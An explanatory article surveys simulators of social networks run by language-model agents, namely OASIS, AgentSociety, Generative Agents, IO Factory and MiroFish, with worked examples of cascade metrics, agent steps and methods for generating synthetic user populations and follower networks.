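# Simulating the spread of information on social networks populated by language-model agents

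## What these simulations are and what they are used for

A simulated social network is a program that imitates a platform such as X or Reddit. It keeps a list of accounts, a record of who follows whom and a store of posts. In the simulations described here, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, controls the accounts, which researchers call agents. For each decision, the program sends the model a prompt containing the post and some facts about the account's situation, and the model's reply determines whether the account shares the post. When researchers write that an agent "reads" or "decides", they mean that the program sent the model one prompt and got text back. They use these networks to study which posts spread widely, whether false claims spread faster than true ones, and whether opinions grow more divided.

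Baumann and Starnini (2026) describe one of the simplest possible runs in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their network has 1,000 agents, and one of their posts reads "Migration must be limited." At the start, a random 2 to 26 per cent of the agents, called seeds, have already shared the post. The researchers then prompt every agent connected to at least one seed to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. The prompt includes the post and the number of accounts the agent follows that support it (2 out of 7, say), and the agent answers YES or NO to resharing it. All agents in a round decide at the same time. The new sharers raise the count for their own contacts, who are prompted in the next round. An agent that answered NO is prompted again only if more of its contacts share the post. The run ends when a round brings no new sharers, and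 the researchers record what fraction of the network has shared the post.

An agent that sees only a count of shares has no single contact as its source for a post, so researchers can measure how far the post spread but can't trace its path. In simulators with a full feed, an agent reshares a specific post from a specific account, so researchers can also trace the path.

### Measuring a cascade

The drawing is a tree, and researchers call it a cascade. The original post sits at the root, and each reshare hangs from the post it copied. Suppose Ana writes a post. Ben, Cal and Dee reshare it from her, Eva and Fay reshare it from Ben, Gus takes it from Eva, and Hal takes it from Gus:

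```
Ana
├── Ben
│   ├── Eva
│   │   └── Gus
│   │       └── Hal
│   └── Fay
├── Cal
└── Dee
```

The size of this cascade is 8, the number of users in it. Its depth is 4, the number of reshares in the longest chain (Ana to Ben to Eva to Gus to Hal). Its breadth is 3, the number of users at the widest level, which is just below Ana.

Structural virality takes more work. It is the average distance between two users in the tree, where distance means the number of links on the path that joins them. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) credits the measure to Goel and colleagues. For a tree of *n* users, with *d* for the distance between users *i* and *j*, it equals

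$$\frac{\sum_{i \lt j} d_{ij}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The sum takes each pair of users once, and the number below the line is the number of pairs, which for eight users is 28. In Ana's tree seven pairs are one link apart, eight are two apart, seven are three apart, four are four apart and two are five apart (Hal with Cal, and Hal with Dee). The distances add up to 70, and 70 divided by 28 is 2.5. Two other trees of the same size show the range:

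| Cascade of eight users | Size | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven reshare directly from Ana | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Ana's cascade as drawn | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| One chain, each from the one before | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.0 |

Depth is a simpler measure than structural virality, but it is less reliable for telling a broadcast from person-to-person spread. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), a study of the Irish abortion referendum, notes that a huge broadcast with a single long branch can have the same depth as a viral cascade. Average depth separates these two cases, but it is misleading when a post passes down a long chain to an account with a large audience. Average depth is then high because nearly everyone in the cascade is far from the root, while structural virality stays low because most of them are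 only two links from one another.

For a large pure broadcast the value approaches 2. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), which uses data from the Chinese microblog Weibo, interprets values near 2 this way. Its examples show that size and virality are separate, since a true story with 630 accounts has a value of about 2 and a false one with only 207 accounts has 9.9. Most cascades are too small for the distinction to matter much. The median value in the Irish data was 1.33, which is the value for any cascade of three users. Conventions also differ, so values from two papers can be compared only after checking the formulas. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of WhatsApp groups, includes each user's zero distance to itself in the average, which would turn Ana's 2.5 into 2.19.

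### Older models of spread

Researchers simulated cascades long before language models existed. In the independent cascade model, each user who shares a post gets one chance to pass it to each contact, and succeeds with a fixed probability *p*. Each attempt is independent of the others, so if *p* is 0.1, a user with one contact who shares the post will share it with probability 0.1, and a user with five such contacts will share it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. A post rarely travels far along any particular chain. The chance that it passes down four given links in a row is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand.

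In the linear threshold model, exposures add up. Each user has a threshold, which the modeller usually draws at random, and shares once the combined weight of the contacts who have shared reaches it. If all contacts have equal weight, the threshold is the fraction of them who must share first. A user with ten contacts and a threshold of 0.3, for example, shares once three of them have. Researchers use both models to study viral marketing, the setting of *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos. The practical problem there is choosing which few customers a company should win over first so that the most others follow.

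In a rule-based agent-based model, the modeller gives many individuals their own rules, lets them interact, and observes the resulting pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare this to a flock of starlings, whose shape comes from each bird's response to its neighbours. They trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. For a social network, a modeller might give each account an opinion between 0 and 1 and let it share any post that lies within 0.2 of its own opinion. Such a model is flexible enough to include a feed, changing friendships and several kinds of user. Its weakness, according to Larooij and Törnberg, is that modellers often chose rules that seemed sensible to them, with little basis in data. They add that after 2010 the method lost ground to research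 that directly analysed the growing stock of digital records.

None of these models includes the text of the post. A rumour about a vaccine and a weather report differ only if the modeller gives them different numbers, usually taken from the record of similar posts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who present a simulator of X and Reddit in *OASIS*, add that a fixed threshold cannot capture how the same person behaves in different contexts. A language-model agent gets the text in its prompt. Baumann and Starnini did not have to set a "contagiousness" for each post by hand, and changing only the wording changed the result. On one of their networks, where agents had five contacts on average, the share of seeds that a post needed to reach half the network ranged from about 6 per cent for one post to 21 per cent for another. They used one small model and four political posts, so the percentages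 will not carry over to other settings.

### Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made language-model agents popular, simulated 25 agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of the game *The Sims*. The agents ran on the version of ChatGPT then available, and each started from one paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances. They walked about, noticed each other and talked. There was no feed, so news could travel only through these conversations.

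A language model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so Park and colleagues stored each agent's memories outside the model. The program records each observation an agent makes as a sentence in a list called the memory stream. Before each decision, it scores every memory for recency, importance and relevance, and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is created (cleaning a room gets a 2, asking someone out an 8). Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight.

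Reflection and planning build on the memory. For reflection, two or three times per game day, the model used the 100 latest memories to generate three questions they could answer. It then wrote general conclusions, such as that a student is dedicated to his research, which were added to the stream as new memories. For planning, the model outlined the day in five to eight blocks, then divided these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, one agent would have eaten lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

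Park and colleagues tested whether news would spread by giving two agents one item each. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she was planning a Valentine's Day party. After two days of game time, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Eight agents (32 per cent) now knew about the candidacy, and thirteen (52 per cent) knew about the party. Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from others attended it.

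Language models readily invent things, so a "yes" in an interview proves little. For each "yes", the researchers searched the agent's memory stream for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one every time. A similar check on whether agents knew one another found six invented answers out of 453. The check did not catch agents that had heard the news but failed to retrieve it, so the news may have reached somewhat more agents than reported. This kind of failure did occur in Smallville. In a separate set of interviews, Rajiv said he had not followed the election closely, although he had heard of Sam's candidacy. The test also did not measure whether the news stayed accurate as it spread. Isabella knew about the candidacy but added, with no basis in any conversation, that Sam would make an announcement the next day.

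The figure of thirteen agents has since become one of the most cited in the field, but a later re-run suggests that it depends heavily on who meets whom. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) has a newer model, DeepSeek, decide whether to tell others about the party and whether to attend, fits a simple curve to each kind of decision, and uses the curves to simulate the party on an assumed acquaintance network of 25 agents. With about six acquaintances per agent, the news reached 11.4 agents on average, close to the original thirteen. With four it reached about 7, and with ten about 19. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. The network density that Park and colleagues report for Smallville works out at about four acquaintances per agent on the first day and eighteen at the end, so it does not settle which network is right. A single run of 25 agents cannot separate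 the effect of the network from anything the language model contributes.

Park and colleagues aimed for believable behavior and did not claim that a real village would have behaved this way. They had 100 people rank interview answers from the full agents, from versions without some or all of the memory, and from crowdworkers who played the same characters. The full agents ranked highest. Later simulators modeled social media feeds instead of a village and ran far more agents. Yang and colleagues, for example, built OASIS to run up to a million. As the simulations grew, people began to expect more from them than plausible behavior.

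### Three uses, and the evidence each one needs

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what it is used for, so Larooij and Törnberg judge each study's checks by its stated purpose.

Many studies try to explain a known pattern, such as groups of like-minded people growing more extreme as they talk. If the pattern appears among the agents, the ingredients of the simulation are enough to produce it. But the cause among people may be different, because, as Larooij and Törnberg stress, several mechanisms can lead to the same overall pattern. An explanation is therefore convincing only if the pattern vanishes when the researcher removes the supposed cause and individual agents act roughly as people do. Language models introduce a further problem, because the model may simply be reproducing a pattern described by studies in its training data.

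To forecast how a particular post will spread, a simulation must produce accurate numbers for that post, even if the mechanism stays obscure. Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real rumours from Twitter and compared the simulated size, depth and breadth with the recorded ones. Averaged over all the rumours, simulated size and breadth were close to the real curves, but depth was too low. They warn that such an average can mislead, because a rumour that spreads too far in the simulation cancels out one that spreads too little. Someone who must decide today whether to answer a rumour needs to know the typical error on a single post, measured on posts that were not used to set up the simulation. They also need to know whether a baseline, such as an independent cascade model fitted to past posts, would have done as well with very little computation. Forecasting is easier when the population consists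 of AI agents, the case Baumann and Starnini have in mind, because they can query the same model that will later write the posts.

The most obviously practical use is comparing platform rules before anyone introduces them. For example, Baumann and Starnini mention that a platform can show the number of a user's contacts who shared a post, the fraction who did, or neither. A simulation may get every absolute number wrong and still show which rule is better, provided that it errs by the same amount under each. This condition fails when agents overreact to the feature being tested. In a Reddit experiment by Yang and colleagues, comments that started with one dislike ended with much lower scores among agents than among people, who tended to push such comments back up. A simulation would therefore probably overstate the benefit of hiding early dislikes on Reddit. Validating this use would require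 comparing the simulated effect of a rule change with the effect measured when a real platform tried it on some of its users.

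## The main platforms and what happens in one time step

Baumann and Starnini's agents see one post and a count of the contacts who shared it. A simulation with a feed has to do more: store thousands of posts, pick a few for each account and record what every account does with them. OASIS does all of this, and it is a good example because it is open source and other groups have reused it. Yang and colleagues released it in November 2024 and revised their paper in 2025.

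### The five parts of OASIS

The environment server is the simulated platform. It is a relational database, a set of tables linked by ID numbers. One table holds users' names, short biographies and follower counts. Others hold posts, comments, likes, dislikes, follows and mutes. A table called the trace records every action, along with the account that took it, the time and any post involved. Researchers who study cascades will use the trace most.

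The recommender determines which posts each account can see. OASIS has one version for X and one for Reddit. The X version mixes posts from followed accounts, ranked by likes, with posts from strangers. It chooses the strangers' posts mainly by how closely their text matches the account's profile and recent posts, and it favours new posts and authors with many followers. The Reddit version ranks posts by votes and age, regardless of which account is viewing them. The program saves the top posts for each account in a recommendation table. To see how much the recommender contributes, Yang and colleagues switched it off for 28 of their 198 rumours. Some entertainment posts still spread, because many fans follow one another. Most other cascades ended early, usually after one broadcast from a large account.

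The agent module turns an account into a prompt containing the account's description, the actions it may take, and a memory of what it has seen and done. The memory includes the numbers of likes and comments on each post and the reasons the model gave for its earlier actions.

The time engine selects which agents are active in each time step, which lasts three minutes in the runs that imitate X. Each account has 24 activation probabilities, one for each hour of the day. When Yang and colleagues set all 24 to 1, so that every agent acted in every step, the simulated cascades matched the real ones less closely.

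The last part, the inference service, runs the language model. The published experiments mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Agents put their requests in a queue, and a manager distributes them across the available graphics processors. Each request has its own identification number, so the answer goes back to the right agent even when thousands are waiting. The service is separate from the other four parts, so researchers can change the model without changing the platform.

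### One agent, one step

In the previous section's cascade, Eva reshared Ana's post after seeing it from Ben. Suppose it is 8:06 p.m. and Eva's activation probability for that hour is 0.4. The time engine draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.4, Eva stays inactive in this step and the program doesn't call the model for her. Suppose the draw is 0.27, so she is active.

The server looks up the post numbers that the recommender has saved for Eva, draws a few at random, and fetches the full text of those posts from the post table. Ben's reshare may be among the saved posts but not be drawn, in which case Eva doesn't see it this time.

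Next, the agent module assembles the prompt. It tells the model that it is a Twitter or Reddit user who will see some posts and should choose from a list of actions, each with a line on when to use it. For reposting, the line is simply that you can do this when you want to spread a post. The entry for doing nothing is more pointed: "Most of the time, you just don't feel like reposting or liking a post". A sentence like this pushes down the rate of sharing for every agent in the network, so the size of a cascade depends partly on its wording. After the actions come Eva's self-description and the format for the answer. The model has to give its reason before it names an action. An answer might look like this (the content is invented, the format is that of OASIS):

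```
{
  "reason": "The bridge closure affects my commute. My friends should know.",
  "functions": [
    {"name": "repost", "arguments": {"post_id": 17}}
  ]
}
```

The format allows several actions in one answer, so Eva could also have followed Ben. Finally, the server carries out the action and updates its tables. A like adds a row to the like table and raises the post's count, which other agents will see. A follow changes whose posts can reach Eva. The server records her repost in the trace, and the post can now appear in the feeds of her followers, including Gus.

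Gus reshares the post in a given step only if he is active, the post is in his draw and the model's output is to repost. If the chances of these are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the chance that he reshares it in that step is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. An hour has twenty steps, so if the post stays on his list and each step is an independent try, the chance that he reshares it within the hour is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. In the independent cascade model, by contrast, each contact who shares the post gives Gus only one chance to reshare it.

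The multiplication also makes errors hard to trace. Cascades in OASIS were too shallow, and a low value for any of the three chances would produce that result. Yang and colleagues suspect the recommender and the thin user profiles, which work well for celebrities but not for the ordinary users in the middle of a chain. This is plausible, but the depth curve alone can't confirm it.

Agents in the same step send their requests at the same time, and the server applies each action when it arrives. On Reddit the age of a post affects its rank, so Yang and colleagues added a clock that converts real elapsed time into simulated time. An action that finishes earlier gets an earlier timestamp. As a side effect, the order of events within a step depends a little on how quickly the hardware responds.

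### Twenty-one actions, of which most runs use a few

The 2024 paper lists 21 actions. An agent can sign up, post, comment, repost, follow, mute, and like or dislike posts and comments, and it can undo most of these. It can also search for posts or users, look at trending topics, refresh its feed, or do nothing.

Hardly any experiment uses all the available actions. In the replay of the 198 rumours, agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing. Yang and colleagues removed the other actions because the small model performed poorly with a long list and they had too little data on how the real users behaved. Agents therefore could not post skeptical comments, so the results omit any effect that such comments have on real cascades. In their polarization experiment, agents had eight actions, including commenting.

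OASIS has changed since the paper. According to a change log from CAMEL-AI (2024), the open-source group that maintains it, a January 2025 update let users quote a post, which means resharing it with their own comment. Since May 2025, researchers can also give each agent its own model, tools and prompt. The current documentation, CAMEL-AI's *Introduction*, lists 23 actions. Two studies that used OASIS may therefore have given their agents quite different options, so a reader should check which actions were available in each run.

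### AgentSociety: messages in a simulated city

OASIS simulates an agent only while it looks at its feed. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent's whole day, including its job, meals and moods. The paper was revised in April 2026, and the journal *iFuture* put the accepted version online in July 2026.

Each agent has a fixed profile (age, gender, education, personality) and a status that changes. For the emotional part of the status, the model picks a word for the agent's current mood, writes a one-sentence thought to go with it, and rates sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10. The agent also has needs, which follow Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory that places hunger and rest below safety, company and personal growth. It has attitudes to particular topics, rated from 0 to 10, and an economic position with wages, taxes, savings and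 a monthly budget.

Each agent makes a plan to meet its most urgent need, then carries it out as a series of actions. In a sample day, one agent commutes to the office at eight, buys and eats lunch after half past twelve, and at half past one feels the need for company. It browses a social network, picks a friend, sends a message and returns to work at two. After each action, the program stores what happened in one list and what the agent thought of it in a second list linked to the first, and updates the agent's emotions and attitudes.

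The agents walk, drive or take the bus around a city with real streets and places, taken from map data. Firms pay wages and adjust prices, a government collects tax, and banks pay interest. The program handles movement and money with ordinary equations, because language models are unreliable at arithmetic and may generate things that are physically impossible.

An average agent has about 492 interactions with its environment per day. About 466 are requests for information from the city simulator, and only 9 are messages. Agents don't post to a public feed but choose which of their family, friends and colleagues to write to. Each relationship has a closeness from 0 to 100. For small talk, an agent tends to pick its closest friend, and for advice about security it might write to a friend in the police. The tone of a message depends on the relationship and the agent's mood, and the reply can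 change that mood.

To study information spread, the design also records an agent's state before and after each message, so researchers can see whether a piece of news made the agent angry and whether the agent then passed it on. They can also interview an agent in the middle of a run without interrupting its simulated day. A component called the supervisor can check each message between sender and receiver, block it, suspend an account or cut the tie between two agents. Piao and colleagues used it in an experiment with hundreds of agents, based on the real case of a woman found in chains in the Chinese city of Xuzhou. Some runs started from neutral messages about the case and others from inflammatory ones. In two further conditions, the supervisor suspended repeat offenders or removed ties that had carried inflammatory messages.

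The same richness makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent doesn't pass on a rumour, it may have found the rumour dull, or it may have been hungry, at work or wanting someone else's company. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to hold many others fixed. Measuring a cascade is also harder than on OASIS. Agents write each message afresh, so the researcher must decide whether "did you hear about the woman in Xuzhou?" and a long angry comment on the local police are the same item. The cascade's measured depth and structural virality depend on that decision.

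A third difficulty is that AgentSociety resembles a private messaging service more than X, because each message goes to a chosen person. Its findings may not hold for a platform where a ranking program picks the audience. In the hurricane simulation, Piao and colleagues compared daily trips with real travel data and found a similar fall and recovery. For inflammatory messages, they report only that the direction of the result agrees with earlier research, which is much weaker support.

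### Two platforms for studying manipulation

Most simulators imitate a platform with their own code. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) instead runs a real server with Mastodon, an open-source alternative to X, and gives each agent an account on it. The agents come from Concordia, a software library in which agents have memories, goals and a life story, and a central "game master" decides what their actions lead to. Every half hour of simulated time, each agent has some chance of opening the app. If it does, it reads its timeline and may post, follow someone or take another action.

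Mastodon's own software determines what an account can do and see, so the researchers don't have to guess at the platform's rules. But the system is small, with at most 100 agents, and its test case is a mayoral election in an invented town. The half-hour step also limits what researchers can study. OASIS replays the first 150 minutes of a rumour in fifty steps, while this system would take five. If a step adds at most one link to a chain of reshares, no chain in that period could be longer than five links.

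By contrast, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on OASIS, which supplies the accounts, follow links, posts and feeds, and adds a model of an influence campaign. Ordinary agents, called civilians, form the audience. Operators pose as normal accounts but receive private instructions from a manager that never posts. The campaign passes through ten phases, such as preparing a story, publishing it and amplifying it, and the current phase limits what operators may do. An agent proposes one action at a time, and the program checks it against the rules before carrying it out.

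IO Factory also separates seeing a post from being changed by it. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, the program records an exposure, and a language model acting as judge rates the post's direction and persuasiveness. A fixed formula then moves the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. It multiplies the persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in the source, the judge's confidence and several other weights, one of which shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again. To isolate the operators' effect, Olejnik and colleagues also run the same population without operators and subtract the opinion change in that run. But their own settings largely determine how far a convincing post can move someone, so they say that their results don't estimate real persuasion.

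### The platforms compared

The table below also includes two earlier simulators, S3 (2023) and HiSim (2024), because both imitate X, though neither has a recommender. Their rows are based on the overview by Yang and colleagues, which doesn't cover comparisons with real data.

| Platform | Date | Most agents reported | What it imitates | Feed ranking | Do follow links change? | Language model | Compared with real data? |
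|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 2023 | 25 | Small town | None | No follow links; agents make acquaintances | ChatGPT of 2023 | No; people rated believability |
| S3 | 2023 | 1,000 | X | None | No | OpenAI models | – |
| HiSim | 2024 | 700 | X | None | No | OpenAI models | – |
| Mastodon testbed | 2024 | 100 | Mastodon (real server) | Mastodon's own timeline | Yes | GPT-4o-mini | No |
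| OASIS | 2024, revised 2025 | 1,000,000 | X and Reddit | By interest (X) or by votes and age (Reddit) | Yes | Llama 3 8B | Yes: 198 rumours on X, comment votes on Reddit |
| AgentSociety | 2025, revised 2026 | About 10,000 | City with private messages | None; a supervisor can block messages | No follow links; ties can weaken or end | DeepSeek-V3 in performance tests | Yes for travel in a hurricane; only in direction for message spread |
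| IO Factory | 2026 | 110,000 | Social platform, through OASIS | Adjustable | Yes | Gemma 4 31B | No |

The agent counts in the table are a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, because researchers rarely checked their largest run. OASIS reached a million agents in a test with invented posts and mostly invented users. The rumours that Yang and colleagues compared with real cascades involved 100 to 700 users each. Olejnik and colleagues ran 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the software could handle that many, but took their measurements from runs a tenth that size. AgentSociety simulates a day for 10,000 agents, but its tests of how messages spread used only hundreds.

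The models in the table are also older or smaller than the best ones available today. Most of these platforms let a researcher use a different model, so this matters less for choosing a platform than for interpreting the published results, which may not hold for other models.

### MiroFish: from documents to a simulated public

OASIS can generate users from population statistics and link them to a small core of real accounts. MiroFish, which drew wide attention in early 2026, generates all its users from a text that someone uploads, such as a news report, a draft policy or a financial signal. The generated users then discuss the text. MiroFish's code repository dates from November 2025 and had 5,532 stars (GitHub bookmarks) by March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

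Emelia's *MiroFish*, a blog post by a software vendor, describes the process. The program first turns the documents into a graph of the people, organisations and topics in the text and the relations between them. A language model then uses this graph to write thousands of personas, each with a personality, a background, an opening position on the topic and relationships with other agents. Another agent sets the rules of the simulation, and an outside service, Zep Cloud, stores the agents' long-term memories. The discussion then runs on two simulated platforms at once, one like Twitter and one like Reddit.

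Both platforms run on OASIS, which powers the core simulation engine according to MiroFish's README. An activated agent in MiroFish therefore goes through roughly the same step as Eva did, with a feed, a prompt and a choice of actions. MiroFish adds a stage before the run, in which it turns the documents into users.

The project page of MiroFish calls it a "Swarm Intelligence Engine, Predicting Anything" and describes the result as a "high-fidelity parallel digital world". The tests of OASIS don't support claims this strong. Yang and colleagues started from real accounts, with real follow lists, old posts and activity patterns, and still got cascades that were too shallow, whereas MiroFish starts from accounts that a language model has made up.

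The opening positions are MiroFish's weakest point. If a document describes a proposed tax and 70 per cent of the personas the model writes oppose it, opposition will probably dominate the simulated debate. But that figure is the model's guess, not a poll result. The discussion may add something to the guess or only repeat it at greater length, and a user watching thousands of characters debate cannot tell which. A fair test would fix the forecast before the event and compare it with the same model's answer when asked directly what the public will think. MiroFish doesn't need to pass this test to be a quick way to collect possible objections to a plan, because an objection can be useful whatever its source.

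### Choosing a platform

How the information travels narrows the choice of platform most. Posts on X or Reddit reach most people through a ranked feed, so studying them calls for OASIS or a system built on it. AgentSociety is a better fit for news shared in family chats or among colleagues, because the sender chooses who receives it. Generative Agents has only conversation, so it is suitable for little beyond a rumour spreading through a village.

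Within these limits, the platform has to contain whatever the researcher wants to change. Comparing two ranking rules requires a swappable recommender, which S3 and HiSim lack. Studying how groups drift apart requires follow links that can form and break during the run. AgentSociety's supervisor already has the controls needed to test account suspensions, while IO Factory has matched runs with and without a coordinated campaign. If the exact behaviour of an existing platform matters, a real Mastodon server is worth the loss of scale.

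A forecast about a real post often depends on which data are available. The rumour replays in OASIS needed each user's profile, follow list and recent posts, as well as the real cascade to check the result. Yang and colleagues collected the user data through X's programming interface, and the cost made them limit the time windows. Someone without such data can still generate a population in OASIS or through MiroFish, but the forecast will then be about invented people, and its error for real people will be unknown.

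Researchers can answer some questions without a platform. To find out how an agent reacts when three of its contacts have shared a post instead of one, they can put each version in a prompt many times and count the answers. Simulating a feed, a clock and a city would only add other reasons for the counts to differ.

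## Setting up the users, the follower network, the feed and the clock

Before the simulation starts, a researcher has to decide who the users are, who follows whom, which posts each user sees and how often each user is active. These settings can change the size of a cascade even when the model and the prompt wording stay the same.

### Users copied from real accounts

The most direct way to create users is to copy them from a platform, as Yang and colleagues did for the rumour replays. Profiles on X are short, so the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write a longer description of each user, including personality traits it inferred from the user's earlier posts. The recommender also used this description, so a wrong guess about a user affects both what the agent shares and what it sees.

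Users copied from real accounts have real combinations of traits and real follow links. But these replays copied only accounts from the recorded cascade, all of which had reshared the post. A forecaster can't choose users this way, because nobody knows in advance who will reshare. The simulated cascade also can't grow past the final size of the real one, which makes it easier to get the size roughly right.

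In *MIDSim*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also built their agents from real accounts on X, Weibo and RedNote (a Chinese lifestyle platform), and compared agents with and without profiles. Without profiles, the agents wrote much the same comment again and again. On Weibo, only 37 per cent of the three-word sequences in their comments were distinct, compared with 75 per cent with profiles and nearly 100 per cent in the real comments.

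A researcher who can't collect accounts can draw on an existing pool. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers about 10.1 million profiles, most from RedNote and just under a million from X. To protect privacy, the service gives out only demographic labels and statistical profiles, not the posts. A language model assigned the labels and people reviewed them, so a user's age or education is partly an estimate.

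### Users generated from population statistics

The alternative is to invent users whose traits match a population's statistics. The obvious method is to look up how many people are in each age group, how many are women and how many have a degree, and then draw each trait separately. This matches the figures for each trait (the marginals) but can badly misrepresent how traits occur together (the joint distribution).

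Take an invented town of 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are 70 or over and 400 have a degree. Few people went to university when the oldest residents were young, so only 30 of the 200 have one. If a program draws age and education separately, it gives 40 per cent of the older residents a degree, which makes 80:

| Group | Real town | Traits drawn separately | Survey fitted to the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
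| Under 70, degree | 370 | 320 | 364 |
| Under 70, no degree | 430 | 480 | 436 |
| 70 or over, degree | 30 | 80 | 36 |
| 70 or over, no degree | 170 | 120 | 164 |

All three columns have the same totals for age and for education. Drawing sex separately as well makes the error worse. If half the town are women but only 8 of the 30 older graduates are women, drawing each attribute separately produces about 40 older women with degrees, five times too many.

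The total variation distance measures this kind of error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in two tables. In the example, each of the four groups is off by 5 percentage points, so the distance is 10 points, and no group made by combining these cells can be off by more than that. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied the measure to a million Korean personas released by Nvidia. For sex, age group and province together, they found a good match with both the population register of April 2026 (a distance of 1.81 points) and the 2024 census of Korean nationals (0.56 points). The dataset does less well on other combinations. According to its documentation, it treats some traits as independent, and Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, checked such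 combinations and found that matching marginals did not guarantee a matching joint distribution. A researcher should therefore check the combinations that matter for the post in question.

The usual remedy is iterative proportional fitting. It starts from records of real people that contain all the traits at once, such as a survey, and rescales them until they match the official totals. Suppose a survey of 200 people in the town found 90 younger graduates, 70 younger non-graduates, 10 older graduates and 30 older non-graduates. Multiplying everything by 5 gives the right number of people in each age group, but 500 graduates instead of 400. So the program multiplies the graduates by 0.8 and the others by 1.2. Now education is right, but there are 780 younger and 220 older people, so it corrects age again, then education, and so on. For a table with entries *x<sub>ij</sub>*, row targets *v<sub>i</sub>*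 and column targets *w<sub>j</sub>*, it alternates two steps:

$$x_{ij} \leftarrow x_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_k x_{ik}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{ij} \leftarrow x_{ij}\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k x_{kj}}$$

The numbers settle at the values in the last column of the table. The count of older graduates is 36, much closer to the real figure of 30 than the earlier 80. It is not exactly right because the method keeps the survey's link between age and education, which was a little weaker than the real one. Each survey record gets a weight, and the program draws users from the records in proportion to these weights. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) creates 500 elderly residents per municipality in this way.

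An exact fit becomes harder to reach as more traits are added. *SocioVerse* (2025) describes fitting gender, race, age group, ideology and party for each American state. The procedure did not converge in most cases, though 888 of the 918 marginals came within 5 per cent of their targets.

A simpler method is to give each agent the full profile of one survey respondent. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, used 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey. No agent can have an impossible combination of traits, but about 100,000 agents share each profile.

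Official statistics also leave out much of what might make someone share a post, such as personality or trust in the news. According to *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), the personality scores of existing persona sets are still far from those of real people. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gap using a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects. Their program finds studies relevant to the task and uses the relationships they report to decide which traits go together. The studies sampled different populations at different times, so a relationship found in one need not hold in the population a researcher wants to simulate.

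Even a perfect joint distribution doesn't ensure that agents disagree. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a small Qwen model and gave them descriptions with details such as age, sex, race and state. On two of three survey questions, all the agents started with the same opinion. The researchers got more variety by training 25 versions of the model, each on posts from a different group of similar users. Asking the agents for their opinions before the run is an easy way to discover this problem.

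### How OASIS turns 196 accounts into a million

Yang and colleagues combined both methods for their largest runs. They started with 196 "core users", which were real accounts from different fields with large followings, and then generated the rest of the users.

For each new user, the program draws an age, a personality type and one of 13 professions from published statistics. It draws each trait independently, which the researchers call a simplification, so it can produce odd combinations such as a teenage judge. A language model then receives the traits and writes a name, a short biography and a longer persona. The model may write a plausible story to explain an odd combination, but such combinations will still be too common.

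The program also draws twice from nine topics of interest, such as sports or entertainment, for each new user. Whenever a drawn topic matches a core user's topic, the new user follows that core user with a fixed probability. The paper gives this probability as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another. If the topics are equally popular and the core users are spread evenly over them, then with a probability of 0.1 each generated user follows about four core users, and each core user gets about 21,000 followers.

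Under this rule, generated users start with no followers, so follow links initially carry posts only outward from the 196 core accounts. The recommender can still show a generated user's reshares to strangers, and agents can follow one another later in the run. But the starting network favours broad, shallow cascades, which makes such a run poorly suited to studying long chains between ordinary people.

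### The follower network

Real follow links are the best choice if the researcher can get them, but a sample contains only the links among its own members. In Liu and colleagues' data, 1,067 X users had 25,643 links, or about 24 each. The 1,476 RedNote users had only 1,933, or 1.3 each, even after the researchers excluded users who hid their connections. A person who follows hundreds of accounts can therefore appear almost isolated in the sample, and it will seem that posts must reach them by some route other than follow links.

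When researchers don't use real links, they generate a network, usually with one of two standard methods. In an Erdős–Rényi network, each possible pair of accounts is linked with the same probability *p*, independently of all other pairs. With *n* accounts, the average account has *p*(*n* − 1) links, and most accounts are close to the average. A network of 1,000 accounts with an average of ten links each is very unlikely to have even one account with 30.

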